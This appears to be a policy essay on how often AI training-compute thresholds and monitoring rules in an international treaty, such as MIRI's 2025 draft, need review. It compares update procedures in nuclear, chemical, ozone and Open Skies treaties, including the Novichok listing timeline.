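# Review Intervals and Update Triggers for Monitoring AI Training Compute

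## What compute monitoring covers and why its rules go out of date

Compute monitoring means tracking the computation that developers use to train AI systems. A government might monitor its own companies, or several governments might monitor one another under a treaty. In both cases, the rules have to specify how large a training run must be before it counts, which chips inspectors examine, what methods they use, and how often they inspect. As engineers improve algorithms and chips, the numbers in these rules eventually become outdated.

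### Counting a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a developer's computers feed the model examples (usually text split into word-sized pieces called tokens), measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second.

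One way to calculate the total is from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on two trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Another way is to multiply the speed of the chips by how long they run. The NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that serves as a common yardstick, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which means it uses 16 binary digits for each value. A thousand H100s working at half that speed, to allow for delays, would perform the same total in four weeks.

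A developer can estimate all of these quantities before switching anything on. An inspector with both totals can check one against the other, which makes a false declaration harder to keep up.

### Why compute stands in for capability

Regulators mostly care about what a model can do and would presumably rather measure that, but a test needs a finished model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that a rule has to stop a dangerous run before it ends. Compute can be measured before then, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

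Frontier training also leaves physical traces, because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Someone looking for large training runs therefore has far fewer places to search than someone looking for clever ideas. Laws in the European Union and California already attach duties to a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer must report a run, accept monitoring or not carry out the run.

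Compute is an input to training, so it is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Two runs of equal size, a few years apart, can produce very different models because the later developer has better algorithms and data. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have also gained capability by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out. Threshold drift is the change over time in what a fixed threshold catches.

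Compute still has some use as a proxy, but the case for using it is strongest before training, when there is no model to test, and much weaker once a model exists. Scher and colleagues leave aside whether FLOP is the right thing to limit.

### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The draft is nonetheless useful because it sets nearly every value that a monitoring regime needs. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI is an American research and advocacy group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

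The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. The largest cluster it leaves outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s. The last column below gives the calculated time for that cluster to reach each threshold at half its 16-bit peak speed.

| What the draft limits | Line | Consequence of crossing it | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | The developer must report the run, get approval and accept monitoring | 15 days |
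| Post-training (further training of an existing model) | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | 5 months |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 4 years |
| Concentrations of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must move the chips into a monitored facility | – |

The lower limit for post-training makes sense because such a run starts from a model that already contains the results of a much larger computation. The cluster limit makes the 10^24 line very slow to reach in secret, but an owner with 16 chips could still pass the reporting line in about two weeks without an inspector present.

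These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The ban would thus forbid training runs of a size that companies have already completed many times, though people could keep using the existing models. The reasoning is that nobody knows which scale is dangerous and that a limit set too high could be fatal. Readers who think catastrophe is much less likely will find that the ban gives up too much, and the draft itself lists forgone benefits and the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

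Other proposals involve only monitoring or warnings. In the early stages of MIRI's own route to the treaty, for example, the two governments would tell each other about the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs, without forbidding any.

How often a regime needs to review its thresholds depends partly on what happens when it misses a training run. Under a reporting rule, officials learn about a model late, whereas under a ban, the dangerous model exists and governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. A ban can therefore tolerate less drift in its thresholds. But MIRI's draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, and if that restriction worked, its thresholds would drift more slowly than those of a treaty that leaves research alone. Because the first effect calls for more frequent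 review and the second for less, a review schedule designed for a halt would need to be recalculated before being used in a milder regime, and vice versa.

### Four settings, and how each goes stale

The compute threshold is the rule that most obviously goes out of date. Suppose a treaty sets it at 10^24 operations. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with fewer than 10^24 operations in a little over a year. The treaty would then permit training that capability, which it used to forbid, even though the threshold had not changed.

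A regime must also define the hardware it covers, in particular the covered chip cluster, which is a set of linked or co-located AI chips large enough to fall under monitoring. Both the size limit and the unit used to measure it can go out of date. The unit, the H100-equivalent, is based on 16-bit speed, but an H100 handles 8-bit values about twice as fast, and developers have learned to train with them. Scher and colleagues already assume 8-bit arithmetic in their cost estimates. Sixteen H100s in 8-bit mode would reach the 10^24 threshold in two years instead of four, yet would still count as 16 H100-equivalents. The size limit also has to shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continues for long enough, ordinary consumer computers will become dangerous, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough.

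Verification methods include chip-level detection and national technical means. Chip-level detection uses AI chips, or equipment attached to them, to find out where the chips are or what they are computing. National technical means are a state's own satellites and intelligence. MIRI's draft relies on both. It gives inspectors the option of limiting the bandwidth of connections between chips, because fast connections are characteristic of the training runs it prohibits. If engineers learn to do large-scale training well over slow connections, this limit will stop very little. The draft would also restrict research on distributed and decentralised training, and this weakness is a good reason to do so.

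The frequency of declarations and inspections also goes out of date, though this is easier to overlook. If inspectors visit a site with a thousand H100s every two weeks, at least one visit falls within any run of 10^24 FLOP, because the chips need 23 days to complete it at half their peak speed. If the owner installs a thousand chips that are two and a half times as fast, the same run takes just over nine days on them. A run that starts on a random day then has about one chance in three of falling entirely between two visits, and an owner who knows the inspection dates can schedule it to do so. The draft avoids this problem at first by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, but the problem returns later because the plan is to inspect less once tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips have been developed.

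### Checking compliance and reviewing the rules

That two-week gap is a checking interval, the time between two inspections, declarations or readings at a monitored site. The review interval is the time between two scheduled reconsiderations of the rules or methods themselves. People confuse the two because both describe how often something happens, but a regime can read its sensors every hour and leave its threshold unchanged for ten years. More frequent checks would not correct an outdated threshold, because inspectors would only be confirming compliance with it more often.

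MIRI's draft schedules a review conference every three years. A fixed schedule lets the parties hold a review without first having to prove that one is needed, but an advance like the transformer can arrive a month after the conference. An update trigger addresses this problem. It is an event or measured value, named in advance, that starts a review or changes a rule without waiting for the scheduled date. For example, a treaty might require a review as soon as a model trained below the threshold matches one trained above it on an agreed set of tests. It is hard to choose a trigger that the parties can measure and will not dispute once it is met.

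Even a prompt review takes time to have any effect, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. The decision lag runs from the cut-off date of the reviewers' evidence to the date the changed rule enters into force. Treaty drafters often shorten it by putting lists, numbers and procedures in a technical annex, which the parties can usually change more easily than the main text.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

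As of December 2026, there is no sign of a binding international agreement to monitor AI compute. The closest thing to a forum for negotiating one is a dialogue between the United States and China, which has so far produced talks about risk, a promised hotline and an unwritten understanding about military AI.

The US-China dialogue on AI began in September 2026 as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments made the dialogue more formal and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House prefers the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the dialogue would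 meet by November.

The talks have produced few results since then. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A further session was due on 27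 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but whether it took place is unconfirmed.

The hotline resembles the part of an early stage in MIRI's staged route where senior officials open secure channels. Nothing either government has published includes the rest of that stage, where each side discloses its hardware and announces its major training runs. The two governments are moving apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

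Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration has an accord with American AI companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists its dates for internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is domestic. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Evidence of how well a treaty's monitoring rules work over time has to come from older agreements on other technologies.

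## Treaty reviews held on a fixed calendar

Four treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons provide for conferences where member states review how the treaty is working. These conferences are the nearest precedents for the three-yearly conference proposed in MIRI's draft. A fixed date gets a review started, but members have a much weaker record of then agreeing to change anything.

### What the four clauses require

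The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those that have them promise to pursue disarmament. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions and use a worldwide network of sensors to detect them, but it has not entered into force.

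| Treaty and clause | First review | Later reviews | Who convenes them | Duty to consider new science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VIII | 5 years after entry into force | Every 5 years | A majority of members, through the governments that keep the treaty's official papers | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article XII | 5 years after entry into force, or earlier if a majority asks | No date in the text, about every 5 years in practice | The members, usually at the previous review conference | Yes |
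| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII, paragraph 22 | Within 6 years of entry into force, with a second within 11 | Every 5 years, unless the members decide otherwise | The conference of all members, in special session | Yes |
| Test-ban treaty, Article VIII | 10 years after entry into force, unless a majority decides otherwise | Every 10 years, if the members vote for it | The conference of all members | Yes |

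The test-ban treaty's review clause makes it harder to call a conference early than to hold one on the ten-year schedule. Under the treaty text in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), a simple majority of those voting can call the next scheduled conference. An earlier one requires consensus or, if that fails, a two-thirds majority. The stricter vote therefore applies when technology has moved quickly and members have the most reason to meet early.

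None of these conferences can amend its treaty by agreeing on a final document. Arms-control researchers Albalawi and Burck (2023) explain that a chemical weapons review can interpret the text, and that an interpretation may change existing obligations or add new ones. The review can also set priorities for the OPCW. Members must then negotiate how to carry out what they agreed. Amendments to the test-ban treaty go to a separate conference, where a single negative vote defeats them.

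### The test-ban treaty's clock has not started

The first review of the test-ban treaty is due ten years after the treaty enters into force, which can happen only once all 44 states on a list have ratified it. If the treaty had entered into force in 1998, the earliest date it allows, the first review would have been due in 2008. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, no review has come due. A preparatory commission has meanwhile built and run most of the monitoring stations, so engineers have decades of experience with the sensors that no review conference has considered. States that have ratified the treaty can meet before it enters into force, but the purpose of those meetings is to speed up ratification.

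A compute treaty that copied this clause would have a worse problem, because its numbers would start to go out of date on the day negotiators settled them. Suppose ratification took two years and the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year. By the time the first review period began, developers could reach the capability the threshold originally represented with a ninth of the computation. Drafters could avoid this by counting the review period from the date of the evidence behind the threshold, which would make a review due when the treaty entered into force or soon after.

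### How technical evidence reaches the delegates

The chemical weapons conferences have the most organised supply of technical evidence. Members must direct the OPCW's Director-General, who heads its staff, to set up a Scientific Advisory Board, whereas such a board is optional under the test-ban treaty. *Developments in Science and Technology* (Timperley, Tang and Forman, 2018) quoted the members' duty to the diplomats preparing that year's review.

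Before each review, the Director-General asks the board to report on what has changed in the past five years. For the 2023 conference, the board drew on scientific papers, patents, and 21 meetings and workshops with 227 presentations, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023). The participants came from 50 member states, and one workshop dealt with AI-assisted chemistry. The Director-General published the report that February alongside the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), which gave his own view of the recommendations. The board's chair briefed the delegates when they met in May, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023).

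By then it was late to influence the outcome. Diplomats had been preparing the review since June 2022, and their working group met 22 times before the conference, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The board's report reached them about eight months into a ten-month process. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) was better timed for the previous review. It came out in April for a conference in November, which left time for the June briefing by Timperley and his colleagues.

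The board addressed most of its 2023 advice on verification to the OPCW's staff and laboratories. It suggested, for example, that inspectors combine satellite and drone imagery with chemical sensors. It also asked the OPCW's laboratory to find out whether newer instruments could identify a banned chemical without a reference sample. The staff could start this work without waiting for the delegates to agree on a text.

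Other advice depended on governments to carry it out. Member states had recently added several chemicals to the convention's lists, through a process separate from the reviews, and very little data on those chemicals had been published. The OPCW board warned that the lack of data was hampering inspections and asked governments to share what they knew. The Director-General repeated the request, but neither he nor the board could compel governments to respond.

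The Biological Weapons Convention has the same duty to consider new science but lacks the institutions to support it. The convention sets up no scientific board, so evidence has come from papers that governments submit and workshops that outside scientists organise before a conference. It also has no inspectorate that could take up a technical recommendation if the delegates fail to agree. It has a small Implementation Support Unit, but Albalawi and Burck point out that the unit's continued existence depends on a decision by the review conference. The OPCW and its budget do not depend on such a decision. A compute-monitoring body would be safer with the chemical model, since its inspectors would keep working through a deadlock.

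### Five conferences without an agreed document

The NPT's members have failed to agree on a final document three times in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

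The 2026 conference lasted four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, revised the draft four times but decided not to put it forward because he saw no consensus. He said a very important reason was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on this language. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament.

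Delegates to the review conference needed everyone's agreement to adopt a document. They cut technical content from the draft but still did not reach agreement. The first draft covered human control over nuclear weapons and ways to reduce risks from emerging technologies. By the fourth revision, little of this remained beyond discussions of the technologies' risks and benefits, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* attributes the cuts to the search for consensus.

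Review conferences for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) failed to reach consensus in 2018 and 2023. In 2023, Russia and Syria refused to accept any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*. The delegates adopted only a factual account of the proceedings. CBW Events, which reports daily from these conferences, says that 71 states joined a statement of regret.

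The conference chair blamed a lack of time. The schedule was tight, with five working days compared with eight in 2018 and ten in 2013, and the delegates had to cover ten years because the 2018 review had failed. The chair of the negotiating committee also mentioned limited time, but told the OPCW (2023) that a "fundamental divergence of views" remained. Albalawi and Burck doubt that a longer conference would have helped, since governments had fixed their positions beforehand. They are probably right, given that the NPT's delegates had four weeks in 2026 and did no better.

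The chemical weapons reviews work by consensus out of custom, but members could legally adopt a document by majority vote, and they already vote at their annual meetings. Before the 2023 review, some governments wanted to explore voting there too, while others thought it would do too much political damage, according to CBW Events (2023). Voting might let a review with well over a hundred members adopt a document when consensus fails. It would do little for a compute agreement that depended on the United States and China, because each would need the other to stay, and a country that was outvoted could leave.

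Failed reviews have left long gaps between agreed outcomes, even though the nominal interval is five years. The NPT's members last agreed on a final document in 2010 and will not hold another review until 2031, a gap of at least 21 years. For the chemical convention, the last agreed review was in 2013 and the next is due in 2028, a gap of about 15 years. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention did agree on a short final document in December 2022, but a regime that changes its numbers only by consensus at a review has to plan for failed reviews.

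### Whether fixed reviews keep verification current

The OPCW kept updating its inspectors' methods after its last agreed review document in 2013, so those methods did not depend on such documents. Its experts added chemical signatures to the database that inspectors use to identify samples, and its partner laboratories practised on new kinds of sample, including biological toxins. By 2023 it had opened a new laboratory, the Centre for Chemistry and Technology. Its inspectors also continued to verify the destruction of declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023.

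The stalled work needed a decision from governments. Albalawi and Burck describe an urgent need to reconsider how the OPCW inspects the chemical industry. The number of plants open to inspection was growing, and the organisation already had a backlog. Members also disagreed about whether the new laboratory should focus on forensic work or on helping countries with peaceful chemistry. An agreed document in 2023 could have given guidance on both questions, but it might not have settled either, since more negotiation would have been needed.

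Technical staff could improve the methods for monitoring an AI chip's activity, as they can the OPCW's laboratory methods, if they have the money and the mandate. Changing a compute threshold or a minimum size for covered clusters is more like changing which chemical plants to inspect, because it would bring new companies under the rules or release others from them. Governments are likely to want to make that decision themselves. The chemical record therefore suggests that the threshold could become outdated even if the methods stayed fairly current.

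The NPT gives weaker evidence either way, because its inspections are carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own governing board and can improve its techniques without a successful NPT review. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in 2026 that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force, but Viet said its machinery had not been updated for some 26 years.

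The main defence of a fixed date is that it makes governments and experts look at the evidence even when they cannot agree on what to do. Russia's delegate took this position in 2026 when, according to the United Nations, he said the conference had fulfilled its mandate to review the treaty. The argument is convenient for a government that had blocked the previous document, but it has some force. The Scientific Advisory Board has delivered a report to all five chemical weapons reviews, including the two that failed, and anyone can still use those reports. The 2023 conference also brought China and Japan closer on clearing the chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China, although no final document recorded it.

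The review deadline accounts for only part of the board's scientific work. The board also meets between reviews, and its working groups on verification and on investigative methods each sat for about two years on their own schedules. The review added a single assessment of the whole field, with a public reply from the OPCW Director-General. But five years is a long time between such assessments. In his reply, the Director-General observed that some technologies the board had earlier called "emerging" were now commonplace in industry.

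Repeated failure also does harm, which this defence tends to leave out. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and the American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Albalawi and Burck worry that if governments get used to reviews without agreement, they will also come to doubt that they share the treaty's norms. A compute regime could reduce that risk by publishing its technical assessment on a fixed date, whether or not a conference agreed on anything, and by allowing some changes to its numbers without waiting for a conference.

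## Changing treaty lists and equipment between review conferences

Several treaties let their members change technical annexes and equipment between review conferences, by a shorter procedure than the one for amending the main text. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention once changed an annex about three months after their council recommended it. But the shorter procedure can still be slow. After someone used an unlisted nerve agent in an English town, members took 27 months to add that type of agent to the list.

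### Two tracks in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Both procedures are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments*. To amend the main text, at least a third of the members must support holding an amendment conference. There, a majority of all members must vote in favour with nobody against, and every government that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. The convention has 193 members, so an amendment needs at least 97 ratifications, and a delay in any one of them delays the amendment for all members.

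The shorter procedure covers administrative and technical matters in the annexes. Members must use it for any change to the Annex on Chemicals, which has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments have to declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous ones. A few annex provisions can be changed only through the harder procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections, in which one member demands an inspection of another at short notice.

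A change begins when a member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it and has 60 days to work out its consequences. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that members adopt or reject it. All members then have 90 days to object, and silence counts as agreement. If nobody objects, the recommendation stands. If somebody does, the next annual conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the conference has chosen another period.

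Changes made on this track bind governments without ratification. A single objection can delay a change but cannot block it. An unopposed proposal should take about a year (90 + 90 + 180 days) if everyone uses all the time allowed.

### Adding the Novichok agents

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019). On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with one in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. In reports of 12 April and 4 September, the OPCW's experts confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

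The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1. The dates below come from the conference decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) and from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

| Step | Time allowed | Date | Days since the proposal |
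|---|---|---|---|
| Three governments submit the proposal | – | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| The Council recommends adoption | 90 days from receipt of the proposal | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation | 10 April 2019 | 176 |
| The conference adopts the change | Next annual session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
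| The Director-General notifies members | No fixed limit | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| The change enters into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

The Director-General and the Council used nearly all of their time, even though the case was urgent and the main facts were known. In January, Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break", according to Canada's ambassador, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons agency agrees to ban Soviet-era nerve agents*. Russia objected in April, shortly before the period ended. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal scientifically substandard and one of its chemicals "theoretical".

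The complaint concerned the three governments' choice to describe whole families of chemicals by their structure, including examples with no known number in the standard chemical registry. A list written this way covers variants before anyone uses them, but it also makes disputes about whether those variants exist more likely.

Russia had submitted its own proposal in November 2018, which the Council voted down in February. During the summer, Russia and the three sponsors consulted the OPCW's staff, and in September Russia submitted a revised version that took account of the Director-General's criticisms. The conference adopted both proposals together, and TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that it did so without a vote. The delay had some benefit, because Schedule 1 gained a group of toxic carbamates that the first proposal had left out.

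The change entered into force 826 days, or about 27 months, after the Salisbury attack. More than seven of those months passed before anyone submitted a proposal. Without the objection, the change would have entered into force in October 2019, about eight months earlier. The decision lag, counted from the OPCW's second laboratory report, was 21 months. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell threefold a year, it would fall about sixfold in the 600 days between the proposal and entry into force, and twelvefold over the full 826 days.

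The delay did less harm than these figures suggest because the schedules only determine what governments declare and what inspectors check. Their introduction states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the attack was already illegal. In MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, the compute threshold determines whether a training run is legal, so a late change would leave dangerous runs legal in the meantime.

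Governments also had to implement the change domestically. Five months before it took effect, the OPCW's staff issued guidance on what members had to declare about the new chemicals (OPCW, 2020). The Australian safeguards office consulted industry, found that nobody in the country had an interest in the chemicals, and amended the regulations in time for 7 June, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. Although Canada had sponsored the change, its treaty series says the change entered into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the date that applied to all members.

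### Two quicker changes

The Novichok decision was the first change to the Annex on Chemicals, but members had already used the same procedure twice to change the convention's Verification Annex, which holds the inspection and reporting rules.

The first case concerned saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison that laboratories also use in medical tests. Governments had to notify the OPCW 30 days before any transfer, even of a few milligrams. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) records a September 1998 meeting where scientists from six countries described their legitimate uses of the toxin and how the transfer rules affected them. Canada asked for an exception, the Council recommended one and nobody objected. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, about 13 months after the seminar. Since then, a government that sends 5 milligrams or less for medical purposes has only had to give notice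 by the time of the transfer.

National law sometimes changed later than the treaty. Finland timed its legislation to match the treaty change, according to OPCW (2000), but the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zu einer verwaltungsmäßigen Modifikation des Chemiewaffenübereinkommens* (2003) shows that the German government sent the necessary ordinance to the upper house of parliament only in April 2003. The delay mattered little because Germany hardly traded in saxitoxin, but a similar delay would matter much more to a company that had to obey a new compute threshold. New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* (New Zealand Legislation, 1999) shortens such delays by defining the test-ban treaty to include any later changes that bind the country, so parliament does not have to pass a new act for each one.

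The second case was Libya, which joined the convention in 2004 and wanted to turn a former chemical weapons plant at Rabta into a factory for medicines. The deadline for converting such plants had passed in April 2003. The Council recommended a new rule for late joiners on 14 October 2004, and OPCW (2005) announced in January that it was in force, without the usual 180-day wait.

That recommendation took much diplomatic work, as the cable *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* shows (Javits, 2004). Javits, the American ambassador to the OPCW, told Washington that Russia and a few others had held out until late in the Council's session, and that diplomats had also had to settle concerns from India and Pakistan. Germany then warned that it might object purely to gain time, because its parliament might not be able to consider the change over Christmas. Germany did not object in the end, but its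 warning shows a limit to approval by silence. A government may object to a change it supports if the period for objections is too short for its own procedures.

### Lists and limits in two other treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a simpler method for some of its lists. Its 1997 Model Additional Protocol is a standard agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. One annex lists nuclear-related activities that a government must declare, and another lists equipment and materials whose export it must report. Under Article 16, the agency's Board of Governors can amend either list on the advice of an expert group open to all member states.

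The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, ties its limits to scientific review. Since 1990, Article 6 has required members to assess their control measures at least every four years, and expert panels must convene at least a year before each assessment. Members can then use the assessment to "adjust" the limits for chemicals that the protocol already controls. An adjustment binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it.

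| Procedure | Who decides | Effect of a single objection | Wait before the change applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes to annexes | The Council recommends, and members approve by silence | The annual conference decides instead | 180 days, unless members choose another period |
| Model Additional Protocol, Annexes I and II | The IAEA's Board of Governors | None, if the Board has enough votes | 4 months |
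| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | All members, by consensus or, as a last resort, two-thirds of those voting, with majorities among both developing and other countries | None, if the required majorities are in favour | 6 months after official notice |

Members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust limits only on chemicals that it already covers. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which governments have to ratify. In September 2007, members agreed by adjustment to phase out one group of refrigerants (HCFCs) sooner, and the new dates became binding about eight months later, in May 2008. In October 2016, they agreed to add another group (HFCs), and this amendment entered into force about 26 months later, in January 2019, only for the countries that had ratified it.

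The distinction between adjustments and amendments would also matter for AI. Lowering a threshold for training compute is like an adjustment, because the quantity is already in the treaty. If developers moved most of their computation from training to answering questions, a treaty that counted only training would need to cover a new quantity, which is more like an amendment. Drafters could avoid the slower amendment process by including both quantities from the start, even if they limited only training.

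The Montreal voting rule works among nearly 200 governments, where developing countries and the rest cannot outvote each other. Like voting at review conferences, it would be harder to copy in an agreement that depended on the United States and China.

### Approving new equipment

Treaties differ most over who must agree before inspectors can use a new instrument. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's staff certify the devices that inspection teams carry, following regulations that the staff prepare. New reference data for the OPCW's database of chemical signatures need approval at a higher level, from the Executive Council. In 2025 the experts who check these data decided to review about 350 sets on unscheduled chemicals that they had evaluated earlier but never sent to the Council (OPCW, 2025). An approved instrument is less useful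 if the data needed to interpret its readings are still awaiting approval.

The IAEA also tests and authorises its own cameras, seals and radiation detectors, often with technical help from member states. Article 6 of the Model Additional Protocol adds three conditions for using new methods during the wider access that the protocol provides: the method must be technically feasible, the Board must have agreed to its use, and the agency must consult the country concerned. The article sets no deadline for these steps, so how long they take depends on the method and on the politics of the Board.

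#### Digital cameras under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty has a much stricter rule. Since 2002, its members have been able to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty limits how sharp their pictures can be, with a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras. Other members therefore have to check both that a new camera works and that its pictures are not too sharp.

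Open Skies members at first relied mainly on film. According to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*, digital sensors first came up in the treaty commission's documents in 2007, and the 2010 review conference acknowledged that members would have to move away from film. TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reports that all 34 members had approved a Russian digital camera by the time the United States certified it in June 2014, seven years after the first discussion.

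The country that owns the aircraft does most of the testing. It then hands over the technical data, which starts a certification period of at least 120 days. During this time, the other members study the data and watch a demonstration, and all of them must agree before the camera can be used, as an American official explained in UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*. In DefenseMirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*, a Russian official counted about 300 flight and ground tests over three years before one such certification, which 64 experts from 22 countries attended. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the technology must also be commercially available to all members, which makes it harder for one country to gain a lasting advantage.

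Approval was faster for a camera that members had already accepted. Members approved one camera for two aircraft in 2016, and in 2018 Russia wanted to use it on a new aircraft, the Tu-214. The first stage of certification began on 21 May and included four demonstration flights with inspectors aboard, according to Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018). More than 70 experts from 23 countries took part in the second stage in September.

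Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* reports that the United States alone then refused to sign and gave no explanation. It signed within days, on 24 September, according to Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018). The process had taken 126 days, close to the minimum. An agreed test gave the other members a technical result to cite, but it did not oblige anyone to accept it.

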